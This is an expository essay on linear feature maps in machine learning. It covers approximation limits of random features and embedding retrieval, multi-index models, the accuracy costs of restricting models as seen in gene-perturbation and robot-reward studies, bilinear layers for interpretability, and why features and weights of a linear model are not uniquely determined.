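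where $c$ is a positive constant. The number of features or the largest readout weight must therefore grow exponentially with $d$. The features can be almost any functions, including deep networks with random weights, provided that nobody chose them with the target in mind. By contrast, earlier work had shown that gradient descent can learn a single ReLU neuron on such inputs.

The argument resembles Barron's. Yehudai and Shamir add up about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons to make a wave that varies along one direction. If that direction is random, the wave has almost no correlation with any function fixed in advance, so no combination of the features with moderate weights can approximate it. If such combinations could approximate every neuron, they could also approximate the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they cannot approximate.

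The theorem does not rule out using a small number of features with huge weights, although Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that this wouldn't work either. It also rules out only very accurate approximations. Dividing a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by $d^3$ divides its output by $d^3$, so the condition is equivalent to approximating a neuron with weights of length 1 to within a squared error of $1/(50 d^6)$. With 100 inputs, that is $2 \times 10^{-14}$. A moderate number of random features may still give a rough approximation. Yehudai and Shamir prove that random features can approximate polynomials, and that the number needed grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree but not with $d$.

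### How many answers fit into $d$ dimensions?

Search systems fix the number of features in advance. An embedding model turns every document into a vector $v$ of $d$ numbers, where $d is usually no more than about 4,000, and every query into another vector $u$ of the same length. The system returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores $u \cdot v$. Each query is a different linear readout of the same $d$ document features, and the question is how many different sets of results these readouts can produce.

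In two dimensions, the obstacle is the same as in XOR. Most models scale their vectors to length 1, so four documents lie on a circle and form the corners of a quadrilateral. No query can rank two opposite corners above the other two, because the diagonals cross and the score at the crossing point would have to be both above and below the cut-off.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, extended this to any number of dimensions. Relevance can be written as a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, where an entry is $+1$ if the document is relevant to the query and $-1$ if not. The sign rank of this table is the lowest rank of any table of real numbers with the same signs. The scores $u \cdot v$ form a table of rank at most $d$. If the model ranks every relevant document above every irrelevant one, subtracting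 a suitable cut-off from each row gives the scores the right signs and raises the rank by at most 1. So $d$ must be at least the sign rank minus 1. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any given $d$ there are relevance patterns that the model cannot rank correctly.

Weller and colleagues then measured how many documents $d$-dimensional vectors can handle in the best case. They used gradient descent to adjust the vectors directly, without any text, with one query for every possible pair of documents. For each $d$, they added documents until training could no longer find vectors that retrieved every pair correctly. A cubic curve fitted these limits closely. Extrapolating it gives limits of 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, which they consider too few for web search.

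However, geometry alone doesn't impose these breaking points. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes a classical construction by Gale in which a linear score in $h$ dimensions can single out any set of up to $h/2$ points, no matter how many points there are. For pairs, put each document at $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$ with its own value of $t$. To retrieve the documents at $t = a$ and $t = b$, use the score

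$$-(t-a)^2 (t-b)^2,$$

which is zero for those two and negative for all others. Multiplied out, it is a weighted sum of $t$, $t^2$, $t^3$ and $t^4$, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Four dimensions are therefore enough for all pairs among any number of documents, and five are enough if all vectors must have length 1.

However, the scores can be almost equal. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies the margin, which is how far scores stay from the cut-off. For pairs among 46 documents in five dimensions, the margin they can guarantee is only about $10^{-8}$, so a tiny change to a document could alter the results. The best margin in any number of dimensions is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, and they prove that a margin of this order needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(n/k)$ for $n$ documents. With $k = 2$,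 going from a million documents to a billion multiplies the required dimensions by only about 1.5. Capacity at this margin then grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the cubic extrapolation looks too pessimistic. Bangachev and colleagues also found that a different training loss from the one Weller and colleagues used could succeed in far fewer dimensions.

*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of relevance patterns in which the required vector dimension grows exponentially with a size parameter. Bangachev and colleagues cite a classical bound showing that $2k + 1$ dimensions are enough if no query has more than $k$ relevant documents. The maximum number of relevant documents per query must therefore also grow exponentially in this family.

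Real embedding models fail long before they reach such limits. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of people and queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Each query has two correct answers, and together the queries cover nearly all pairs among 46 of the profiles. Leading models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get even 20% of the correct answers into their top 100 results. Weller and colleagues attributed this to limited dimension, but freely adjusted vectors could handle the same 46 profiles in 12 dimensions.

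In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the document vectors caused poor retrieval. They froze these vectors and used the correct answers to compute a good query vector for each query. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, the computed vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, while trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. One model fine-tuned on LIMIT was perfect on the training queries but found only 6.8% of the answers to new ones. Computing a vector from the answers is much easier than computing one from the words of a query, so perhaps no encoder can reach 95%. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that the number of dimensions is the main problem.

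Wikum and colleagues also constructed a retrieval task that a small ReLU network can solve perfectly but that is hard to learn. Any algorithm that uses the training data only through averages, as some forms of gradient descent do, would need exponentially many steps to beat random guessing by a useful amount. The task is hard because it depends on hidden parities of the query's keywords, and parity extends XOR to more than two inputs.

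### When the target depends on a few directions

XOR needed only one linear feature once the readout could be nonlinear. In general, a linear feature map loses nothing if the target has the form

$$f(x) = g(W^\top x),$$

where $W$ has $k$ columns and $g$ can be any function of $k$ numbers. Statisticians call this a multi-index model and the search for $W$ sufficient dimension reduction. The product of the two tooth features, $z_1 z_2$, is an example with three inputs and $k = 2$. Every function has this form if $k = d$, so the assumption only has content when $k$ is small.

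When the target depends only on the few directions that $W$ keeps, a designer who knows $W$ can use far fewer fixed features. With ten inputs but only two relevant directions, the features only need to approximate a function of two variables, so Barron's lower bound falls like $1/n$ instead of $n^{-0.2}$. If the target also depends on other directions, even an unrestricted $g$ can't recover the information that $W$ discards. For example, if the target is the sum of the squares of 100 independent, normally distributed inputs, ten linear features explain at most 10% of its variance, because the target depends equally on every direction.

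The analyst usually has to estimate $W$ from data. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) reviews the methods, some of which find $W$ first and then fit $g$. An early one, sliced inverse regression, sorts the data by output, cuts them into slices and averages the inputs in each slice. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, these averages differ only along directions in the subspace of $W$. The method can fail for other input distributions, and it fails for a target such as $y = z^2$ because positive and negative values of $z$ cancel in every slice.

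Follain and Bach (2023), in *Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation*, estimate $W$ and $g$ together and need much weaker assumptions. They use the gradient $\nabla f$, which lists how fast the output changes with each input. Changes in the null space of $W^\top$ do not affect the output, so the gradient always lies in the column space of $W$. For $z_1 z_2$, the gradient at the tooth $(4, 2, 3)$ is $(-21, 6, 6)$, and its last two entries are equal at every other tooth too. Averaging the gradients could hide a direction because positive and negative values can cancel, as the slopes of $|x|$ did in the previous section. Follain and Bach therefore average the matrix $\nabla f\, \nabla f^\top$, whose diagonal entries are squares and cannot cancel. The average has rank at most $k$.

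The method minimises the prediction error on the data plus a penalty on the fitted function's derivatives. Ideally the penalty would be the rank of a matrix built from those derivatives, but rank is hard to optimise because it changes in whole-number jumps. The method therefore uses a smoother penalty that still favours functions that depend on few directions in the input.

To compute it, they write $f$ as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin $1$, $x$, $(x^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and of their products across inputs. A function ignores an input exactly when every polynomial containing that input has a coefficient of zero, so the penalty can remove an input by shrinking these coefficients as a group. This works only if the irrelevant directions line up with the axes. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^2/2$ depends on both inputs and requires three polynomials besides the constant. If we rotate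 the axes by 45°, the first input becomes $u = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the function becomes $u^2$. It then requires only one polynomial besides the constant, and the second axis is irrelevant. The algorithm alternates between fitting the coefficients and rotating the axes towards the directions that matter most to the current fit. It can also estimate $k$. Follain and Bach prove that the expected prediction error approaches the lowest possible value as the data grow, but this guarantee does not cover the accuracy of $W$.

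$W$ can be hard to learn even when $k$ is small. The parity of a hidden subset of bits has $k = 1$, yet Kearns showed in 1993 that algorithms restricted to averages over the data cannot learn it efficiently. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that targets can be easier when a learner can pick them up in stages. For $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs of $\pm 1$, a learner can find $x_1$ first and then add one input at a time, which it cannot do for the product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone. The paper also shows that, for a generic class of multi-index models, neural networks trained by gradient descent need close to the minimum number of examples that any method would need.

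With a good estimate of $W$, an inspector can still identify in advance input changes that won't affect the output, however complicated $g$ is. But the inspector can't determine from $W$ alone whether raising an input raises or lowers the output, because that also depends on $g$. If there are only one or two features, the inspector can plot $g$ to see the effect, but with ten, $g$ can be as hard to understand as any other function of ten variables.

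## How much accuracy is lost in practice?

The bounds in the previous section describe the best model in a class. A learning algorithm still has to find a good model from limited data, and that can be easier in a small class. Restricting a model to linear maps can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on one task and improve it on another.

### Two sources of error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out when a restriction hurts without having to define interpretability. They assume only that somebody has marked some models in a class $H$ as interpretable, and that the algorithm must choose from this subset, $H_I$. For instance, $H$ could be all neural networks up to a certain size and $H_I$ the linear ones among them. The algorithm picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the training data. Its error rate on new data is the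 sum of two parts:

- the approximation error, which is the lowest error rate of any model in the class;
- the estimation error, which is how much worse the chosen model does than that best one.

Every model in $H_I$ is also in $H$, so the restriction cannot lower the approximation error. But it can lower the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

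The same split works for squared error, where a simple case has an exact formula. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of 200 independent, normally distributed features, plus noise with variance 1. Ten of the features matter a lot, and the other 190 together contribute a variance of only 0.2. A regression on all 200 features has an approximation error of 1, which is just the noise. A regression on the ten important ones has an approximation error of 1.2. If a regression with $p$ features and approximation error $s$ learns from $n$ examples, its expected error on new data is

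$$s \cdot \frac{n-1}{n-p-1}.$$

| Training examples | Error with 10 features (approximation + estimation) | Error with 200 features (approximation + estimation) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.20 + 0.04 = 1.24 | 1.00 + 2.02 = 3.02 |
| 1,150 | 1.20 + 0.01 = 1.21 | 1.00 + 0.21 = 1.21 |
| 10,000 | 1.20 + 0.00 = 1.20 | 1.00 + 0.02 = 1.02 |

The restriction more than halves the error with 300 examples but raises it by 18% with 10,000.

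For classifiers, Dziugaite and colleagues use a general bound based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the models in a class can assign every possible combination of labels. For linear classifiers with two inputs it is 3, since they can label three corners of a square in any way but cannot compute XOR on all four. With $d$ inputs it is $d + 1$. The bound on the estimation error is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{VC dimension}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so a class with 100 times the VC dimension needs 100 times the data for the same guarantee. The bound describes the worst case, but on a particular kind of data, a class with a huge or even infinite VC dimension may behave like a much smaller one. Restricting the class then reduces the estimation error only a little.

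A small class can lose even this advantage if the large class contains a nearly perfect model. The estimation error in the large class may then shrink like $C/n$ instead of $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures the size of the class. Ignoring constants, a small class with $C = 10$ at the slower rate and a large class with $C = 1{,}000$ at the faster rate both have an estimation error of 0.01 at 100,000 examples. At a million examples, the large class has less of both kinds of error.

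Restricting a model's form can make training harder even when the best model of that form is just as accurate. One example is rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes/no conditions that must all hold. These rules are fairly readable, but under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn to produce them. Learning becomes easy if the algorithm may use a larger set of features, one for each triple of conditions, that record whether at least one of the three holds. The algorithm then looks for a set of these features that must all equal 1, and any "A or B or C" rule can be written this way. However, 20 inputs give 64,000 such features, and the resulting rule may use many of them. This larger model is linear, because it adds up the chosen features and checks whether the sum is high enough, but it is harder to read than the "A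 or B or C" rule.

The analysis holds only if the training data doesn't influence which models count as interpretable. Its guarantees don't apply when an analyst fits dozens of models and then decides that the most accurate one is readable enough.

### Predicting what happens when genes are switched on

Predicting how a living cell responds to a change in one gene's activity seems like a hard test for a fully linear model, because cells are so complicated. Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. But 19,264 genes form over 185 million pairs, far too many to test, so a model that could predict the outcome would be very useful. Several groups have trained deep "foundation models" on data from millions of single cells, partly for this purpose.

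Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these models and two other deep ones with deliberately simple baselines. For the first dataset, other researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the deep models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other half, using five random splits.

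The main baseline just adds up the two single effects:

$$\hat y = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing},$$

where $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the activity levels after raising gene A or gene B alone and $y^{\varnothing}$ are the levels in untreated cells. If some other gene has a level of 5 in untreated cells, 7 after raising A and 4 after raising B, the prediction for both together is $7 + 4 - 5 = 6$. This baseline has nothing to learn from the pairs. Yet every deep model had a substantially larger error than it did, measured over the 1,000 most active genes. Other measures and other selections of genes gave the same overall result.

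The additive baseline cannot represent interactions, meaning cases where a pair's effect on a gene differs from the sum by more than noise would explain. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, or about 4%. None of the deep models was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change, even though a nonlinear model should help here. Predicting no change is equivalent to predicting that large combined effects will fall short of the sum, which is the most common kind of interaction in these data. The deep models rarely predicted that a pair would have more than the summed effect, and when they did they were usually wrong.

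In the second experiment, the models had to predict the effect of a gene that nobody had perturbed in the training data. The additive baseline can't do this. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model instead,

$$Y \approx G\,W P^\top + b,$$

where $Y$ has a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. Each row of $G$ describes a measured gene with ten numbers, which come from a PCA of the training data. Each row of $P$ describes a perturbed gene, using that gene's own row of $G$. So the only thing left to fit is $W$, a table of 100 weights, and $b$ is each gene's average over the training perturbations. For a new perturbation, one looks up the gene's ten numbers and multiplies. They also tried an even simpler baseline that always predicts $b$. Across three datasets, no deep model consistently beat either the linear model or the plain average.

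Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested a linear decoder on its own. They took the vectors that three of the deep models had learned for genes or perturbations and put them into the linear model in place of $G$ or $P$. With vectors from scGPT or GEARS, two of those deep models, the linear version did at least as well as the original model with its nonlinear decoder. The linear version is also easier to read, because each column of $GW$ lists how much every gene changes when one number in the description of a perturbation goes up by 1. But the original decoders could barely beat an average, so they were easy to match. Using a linear decoder might lose much more accuracy in a model whose nonlinear decoder worked well.

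The most accurate approach overall was a linear model whose $P$ came from a separate set of perturbation experiments. For two of the three datasets, those experiments used a different cell line. Vectors that deep models had learned from millions of unperturbed cells helped only a little. The deep models seem to have lacked the right kind of data, and their extra expressiveness couldn't make up for it.

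The deep models' own papers had reported better results, perhaps partly because of the baselines they used. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to predict no change for any gene it hasn't seen. To avoid putting the deep models at a similar disadvantage, they asked the developers of each one to check their code. Still, their benchmark has only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and they limited fine-tuning to three days per model.

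### Does the result hold up?

Several groups have found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, report that a simple baseline beat the best deep models. *Systema*, a framework for testing such predictions, covers ten datasets from five cell lines. Its baselines, which are averages over perturbed cells, performed about as well as three established deep methods. An average can score well if most perturbations push cells in a similar direction, so a good score is poor evidence that a model captures anything specific to a particular gene. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extends the comparison to a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

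Researchers have since looked for benchmark measures on which the foundation models do better, and found some. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out". The choice of measure can easily change the ranking. Suppose the true changes in three genes are $(2, -1, 0)$ and a model predicts $(4, -2, 0)$. Its squared error is 5, the same as for predicting no change. But the correlation between predicted and true changes is perfect, because correlation doesn't depend on their overall scale. A biologist could use this model to find which genes go up, but not to estimate by how much.

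Measured accuracy also depends on which genes are scored. In a talk, Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) listed drawbacks of every option. If all genes are scored, noise can hide the signal. If only the most active genes are scored, they may not be the relevant ones. Scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out all the negative examples, so the score doesn't penalize a model for predicting changes where there are none.

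So the finding that linear models match deep ones here depends on the measure and could change with better training data. But it does show that, on a real scientific problem, linear models did not perform visibly worse than expensive, well-publicised deep models on the measures researchers commonly used.

### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, her *Please stop explaining black box models for high stakes decisions* (2018) gives examples of interpretable models that match the state of the art, and of cases where choosing one improved the results. If a simple model is just as accurate, there is no reason to use an opaque one and then try to explain it.

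Rudin and Lesia Semenova also gave a reason to expect such models to exist. Many tasks have a large number of models whose accuracy is close to the best. The larger and more varied this collection, called a Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

Correlated inputs are one source of such near-ties. Suppose two measurements each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the true outcome is their average. A model that uses only the first measurement leaves only 0.5% of the outcome's variance unexplained. With dozens of correlated measurements, many different weightings give almost the same predictions, and some of them use only a few of the measurements. Noise adds further ties, because a test can't separate models that differ by less than its uncertainty. For example, an accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

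Other researchers have found that simpler models do worse. Dziugaite and colleagues cite healthcare work in which opaque models were more accurate but doctors still rejected them. They see no contradiction between these results and Rudin's. A simple model does well when the approximation error it adds is small compared with the estimation error it removes, and this varies from task to task. Rudin's examples therefore can't establish that many near-equal models exist in general, and one has to check for them in each task.

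The accuracy lost probably depends mostly on the inputs. When these are things like age or blood pressure, people have already done much of what a feature map does by deciding what to measure. Even the additive baseline in the gene example, which looks linear, relies on a nonlinear feature chosen in advance, because the activity levels are logarithms. Suppose raising gene A doubles another gene's activity from 100 to 200, and raising gene B triples it to 300. The natural guess for raising both is a sixfold increase to 600, which is what adding the two effects on the log scale predicts. Adding the raw changes would predict 400.

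### Rewards for robots

Where nobody has made such choices, linear models can fail completely. Consider a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee and should keep it away from a laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, express closeness to the laptop as

$$\phi = \max(0.3 - \text{distance},\ 0),$$

with the horizontal distance in metres. Directly above the laptop $\phi$ is 0.3, and at 30 cm to the left or right it is 0. But a linear function of the arm's position has to be halfway between its values on the two sides when it is in the middle. If it is 0 on both sides, it is 0 above the laptop as well. Over any region centred on the laptop, the best linear fit is a constant, which explains none of the variation. More data would not help, because the error is all approximation error.

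For this reason, roboticists have usually written a robot's reward function (the score it tries to maximise) as a weighted sum of hand-designed features. A person then compares pairs of possible movements, and an algorithm estimates the weights from those comparisons. The weights are easy to read, but the person may care about something that isn't among the features.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, measured this loss of accuracy in a driving simulator. Their four hand-coded features covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding the other car. The speed feature was $-(v - 1)^2$, which is highest at a speed of 1. Its weight can represent how much a driver cares about that speed, but not that she would rather go at 0.8. Fifteen licensed drivers each chose between 100 pairs of trajectories for training and another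 75 for testing. Katz and colleagues compared a model that used only the four features with one that added a fifth, computed by a small neural network.

Adding the fifth, learned feature improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. Drivers whose choices the four hand-coded features already predicted well gained little, and the only driver who gained nothing was the one those features had predicted best. Using only the four features caused almost no error for some drivers but was the main source of error for others, and most of this variation is lost in the average. With only the hand-coded features, the best trajectory was also almost the same for every driver but one, whereas with the learned feature the trajectories varied.

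It is a little surprising that this worked with so little data. The network has about 600 parameters, and each driver supplied 70 comparisons to fit them (the other 30 were used to pick the best of 40 training runs). The hand-coded features probably helped, because the network only had to learn what they left out.

The gain came with a loss of readability. Katz and colleagues could no longer read the fifth feature off a formula, so they plotted slices of it. For one driver, it peaked when the car pointed straight ahead and dropped near the other car. It also had the same value in front of the other car as behind it. This was an artefact, because the network received only the distance between the cars and could not distinguish the two positions. When they added an input that could, the driver's preference for being in front appeared. A nonlinear feature map can therefore also miss a preference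 if its inputs leave out relevant information.

Bobu and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both approaches by having people teach a robot one feature at a time. To teach distance from a laptop, a person guides the robot's arm from above the laptop to a spot far away, a few times in different directions. A small neural network learns a feature that decreases along each path, and the robot then learns from further input how to combine its features into a reward. In tests on a real arm with an expert teacher, rewards built this way generalised better than rewards that a deep network learned directly from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data points. The results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator.

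The size of that advantage should be read with caution because, in the tests with one missing feature, the true reward was itself a weighted sum of three features, so the structured model already had the right form. Bobu and colleagues also tested a linear reward on random features instead of ones taught by a person, and it consistently did worse than the deep network.

### Fewer features in the readout

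Most deep classifiers already have a linear readout, so requiring one loses no accuracy. But a network with 2,000 features gives each class 2,000 weights, which is too many for a person to read. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) keeps the deep features and refits the readout with an elastic net, which penalizes the absolute values and the squares of the weights. The absolute-value penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. A stronger penalty leaves fewer features and usually fits the training data less well. A designer can refit with several penalty strengths to see how much accuracy each additional feature adds, then choose how many to keep.

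The method works for any deep network with a linear last layer. The paper includes experiments in which people used the sparse readouts to detect spurious correlations and to work out why a network misclassified an input. But a feature's weight in the readout doesn't show whether the feature responds to two unrelated things, even when the readout uses only a few features.

### Multiplying two weighted sums

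So far, making a model more expressive has meant adding a part that nobody can read from its weights. A bilinear layer avoids this to some extent. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

$$g(x) = (w \cdot x)(v \cdot x).$$

With $w = v = (1, -1)$, the output is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. For inputs of 0 and 1, one such unit therefore computes XOR, which no linear classifier can compute.

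Many current language models already contain layers that multiply two weighted sums, but they first pass one of the two through a nonlinear function such as Swish. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) leaves that function out. In the paper's language models, bilinear layers reached the same loss as the usual layers when trained for the same time, and a marginally worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which bilinear layers beat ReLU layers and came close to the best layers with Swish. If this holds for the largest models, using bilinear layers sacrifices very little accuracy.

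In return, an inspector can analyse the weights directly. Every output of a bilinear layer, and every weighted sum of outputs, has the form $x^\top Q x$ for some symmetric matrix $Q$, which lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. As with the covariance matrix in PCA, $Q$ has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (e_i \cdot x)^2.$$

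The product of the two tooth features from the first section, $z_1 z_2$, is a bilinear function of length, width and height. Its eigenvectors are:

| Direction (length, width, height) | Eigenvalue | Contribution for the tooth $(4, 2, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(-0.17,\ 0.70,\ 0.70)$ | $2.12$ | $16.7$ |
| $(0.99,\ 0.12,\ 0.12)$ | $-2.12$ | $-43.7$ |
| $(0,\ 0.71,\ -0.71)$ | $0$ | $0$ |

The contributions add up to $-27$, as before. The table shows that, for teeth of ordinary proportions, width and height raise the output and length lowers it, which is hard to see from the product. The last row is again the map's null space. Because each term is a square, an input and its negative give the same output.

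Pearce and colleagues applied this to a small classifier of handwritten digits. Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, but most were close to zero, and keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors looked like pieces of the digit, such as the top stroke of a 5. They were also similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means the same direction). In models trained without regularisation, some eigenvectors picked out stray pixels at the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues also used the weights, without running the model, to design changes to images that fooled the classifier. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the classifier computes.

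In another test, the correct label was "true" if an image resembled either a hidden picture of a 1 or its negative. A linear score cannot be high for both and low for images in between. The bilinear model solved the task with essentially one eigenvector, which matched the hidden picture. Researchers had previously worked out the rule from an ordinary network, but needed the training data and a hint.

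The method becomes less complete in language models. Pearce and colleagues found a feature in a six-layer model that becomes active after words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It responds when a negation and a negative sentiment occur together. Two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66 explain how. A sentiment alone excites both about equally, so their contributions cancel, but with a negation present the positive one dominates. This is the identity

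$$ab = \tfrac14 (a+b)^2 - \tfrac14 (a-b)^2,$$

which is zero unless both $a$ and $b$ are present. The two eigenvectors reproduce the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when it is active. Pearce and colleagues say that they picked this example by hand, though for most features in three models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 whenever the feature was active.

A single bilinear layer can compute only quadratic functions, so it can't compute the parity of three bits, which requires the product of all three. Two stacked layers can compute products of four inputs, but there are too many to inspect together. With 1,000 inputs, one output of a single layer involves about 500,000 pairs, while one output of a two-layer stack can involve about 42 billion products of four inputs. In practice, an inspector has to examine one layer at a time.

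To do that, the inspector also needs to know which of a layer's outputs are worth examining. In the digit classifier, these are the ten digits. The middle layers of a language model have no such labels, so Pearce and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Those directions depend on the autoencoder's training data, so the analysis no longer relies on the weights alone. An eigenvector also may not stand for a single concept. Eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, and if the concepts a layer uses are not, one eigenvector may mix several concepts.

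## What do the weights and directions of a linear map leave unsaid?

Even a fully linear model doesn't have one correct list of features to inspect, because many different sets of features compute exactly the same function.

### One function, many sets of features

The tooth map in the first section computes a size feature, $z_1$, and a shape feature, $z_2$, and its readout is $y = 0.5z_1 + 2z_2$. Now replace the two features with

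$$z_1' = \tfrac13(z_1 - z_2) = \text{length}, \qquad z_2' = \tfrac13(2z_1 + z_2) = \text{width} + \text{height}.$$

The readout $y = -3.5z_1' + 2.5z_2'$ gives every tooth the same output as before. One analyst could report that the model uses size and shape, and another that it uses length and the sum of width and height. Both would be right, and no test of the model's predictions could favor one description over the other.

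The same trick works for any linear feature map $z = W^\top x$ with readout weights $v$. If $M$ is any invertible $k \times k$ matrix, then

$$v^\top W^\top x = (M^{-\top} v)^\top (M W^\top x),$$

so the features $MW^\top x$ with the readout weights $M^{-\top}v$ give the same outputs. $M$ has $k^2$ entries, so with 100 features there are 10,000 numbers that the model's behaviour doesn't determine. A nonlinear readout leaves the same freedom if it can begin by undoing $M$. A ReLU on each feature removes most of it, because mixing the features before the ReLU usually changes the function.

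The null space is the same for every $M$. The change $(0, 1, -1)$ has no effect on the output of either version of the tooth map, so an auditor's list of blind spots remains valid whichever features the analyst chooses. A claim about a single feature, however, holds for only one choice of $M$. For the same reason, two training runs can end with very different weights but the same function, so a fair comparison uses the subspaces or the product of all the layers.

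### Assumptions that single out one set

To choose among the equivalent sets, an analyst has to add a criterion. The variance criterion of PCA usually gives a unique answer, but not always a meaningful one. Suppose a signal $s$ and a disturbance $n$ are independent with variance 1, and two sensors record

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The first principal component is $0.85x_1 + 0.53x_2$, which equals $0.85s + 1.38n$. The second equals $-0.53s + 0.32n$. Both mix the signal $s$ with the disturbance $n$, because principal components are chosen by variance, which does not distinguish one source from another.

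Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding features that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. The usual first step is to transform the data so that all features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Rotating these features keeps them uncorrelated with variance 1, so the remaining step is to find the rotation that makes them independent.

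Whether the data determine the rotation depends on the distribution of the sources. If the sources are Gaussian (normally distributed), every rotation produces independent features, and more data can't help. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, review this old problem and its solution, which is to assume sources that are not Gaussian. Suppose $s$ and $n$ are coin flips with values of 1 and −1. The rotated features

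$$u = \frac{s + n}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s - n}{\sqrt2}$$

are uncorrelated, but $u$ is zero exactly when $v$ is not. They are therefore dependent, and ICA can reject them. Many ICA algorithms do this by searching for features that are as far from Gaussian as possible, because mixing independent sources tends to make them more Gaussian. Here the average fourth power is 1 for $s$ and 2 for $u$, while a Gaussian with variance 1 has 3.

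For the two sensors, ICA finds $x_1 - x_2 = s$ and $x_2 = n$. The directions $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$ are not perpendicular, so PCA cannot return them both. If the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and there are as many sensors as sources, ICA determines the features except for their order, sign and scale. Without independence, for example when two properties of a tooth tend to occur together, ICA may return features that match neither property.

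With a nonlinear feature map, these assumptions are no longer enough. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are infinitely many solutions if any function may have mixed the sources. Suppose we have data on people's heights and weights, and we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. Every percentile is equally common at every height, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and percentile together still determine weight, so no information is lost. By the criterion of independence, height is therefore one of the original sources, but swapping height and weight in this procedure would make weight a source instead. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, since any observed variable could count as an independent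 component. Non-Gaussianity doesn't help either, because a nonlinear map can stretch a feature into any distribution.

According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, the nonlinear problem can become solvable if we also know the order of the data in time or observe another variable that affects the sources' distribution. For example, if the height and weight data also record each person's country, we can require independence within every country. A percentile computed from the pooled data would usually not meet this requirement.

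A linear map therefore doesn't guarantee unique features. It reduces the problem to finding a rotation, which the assumptions of independence and non-Gaussianity can then determine. An analyst who names the features of a linear model relies on these or similar assumptions, even if all the model's weights are public.

### Large weights on irrelevant inputs

If the analyst only cares about the finished formula, the input weights are unique as long as no input is a weighted sum of the others, but they can still mislead. If the task for the two sensors is now to predict $s$, the exact readout is $x_1 - x_2$, with weights $(1, -1)$. The second sensor records only $n$, which is independent of $s$, but its weight is as large as the first sensor's. Someone who treats the size of a weight as a measure of importance will therefore wrongly conclude that both sensors record the signal.

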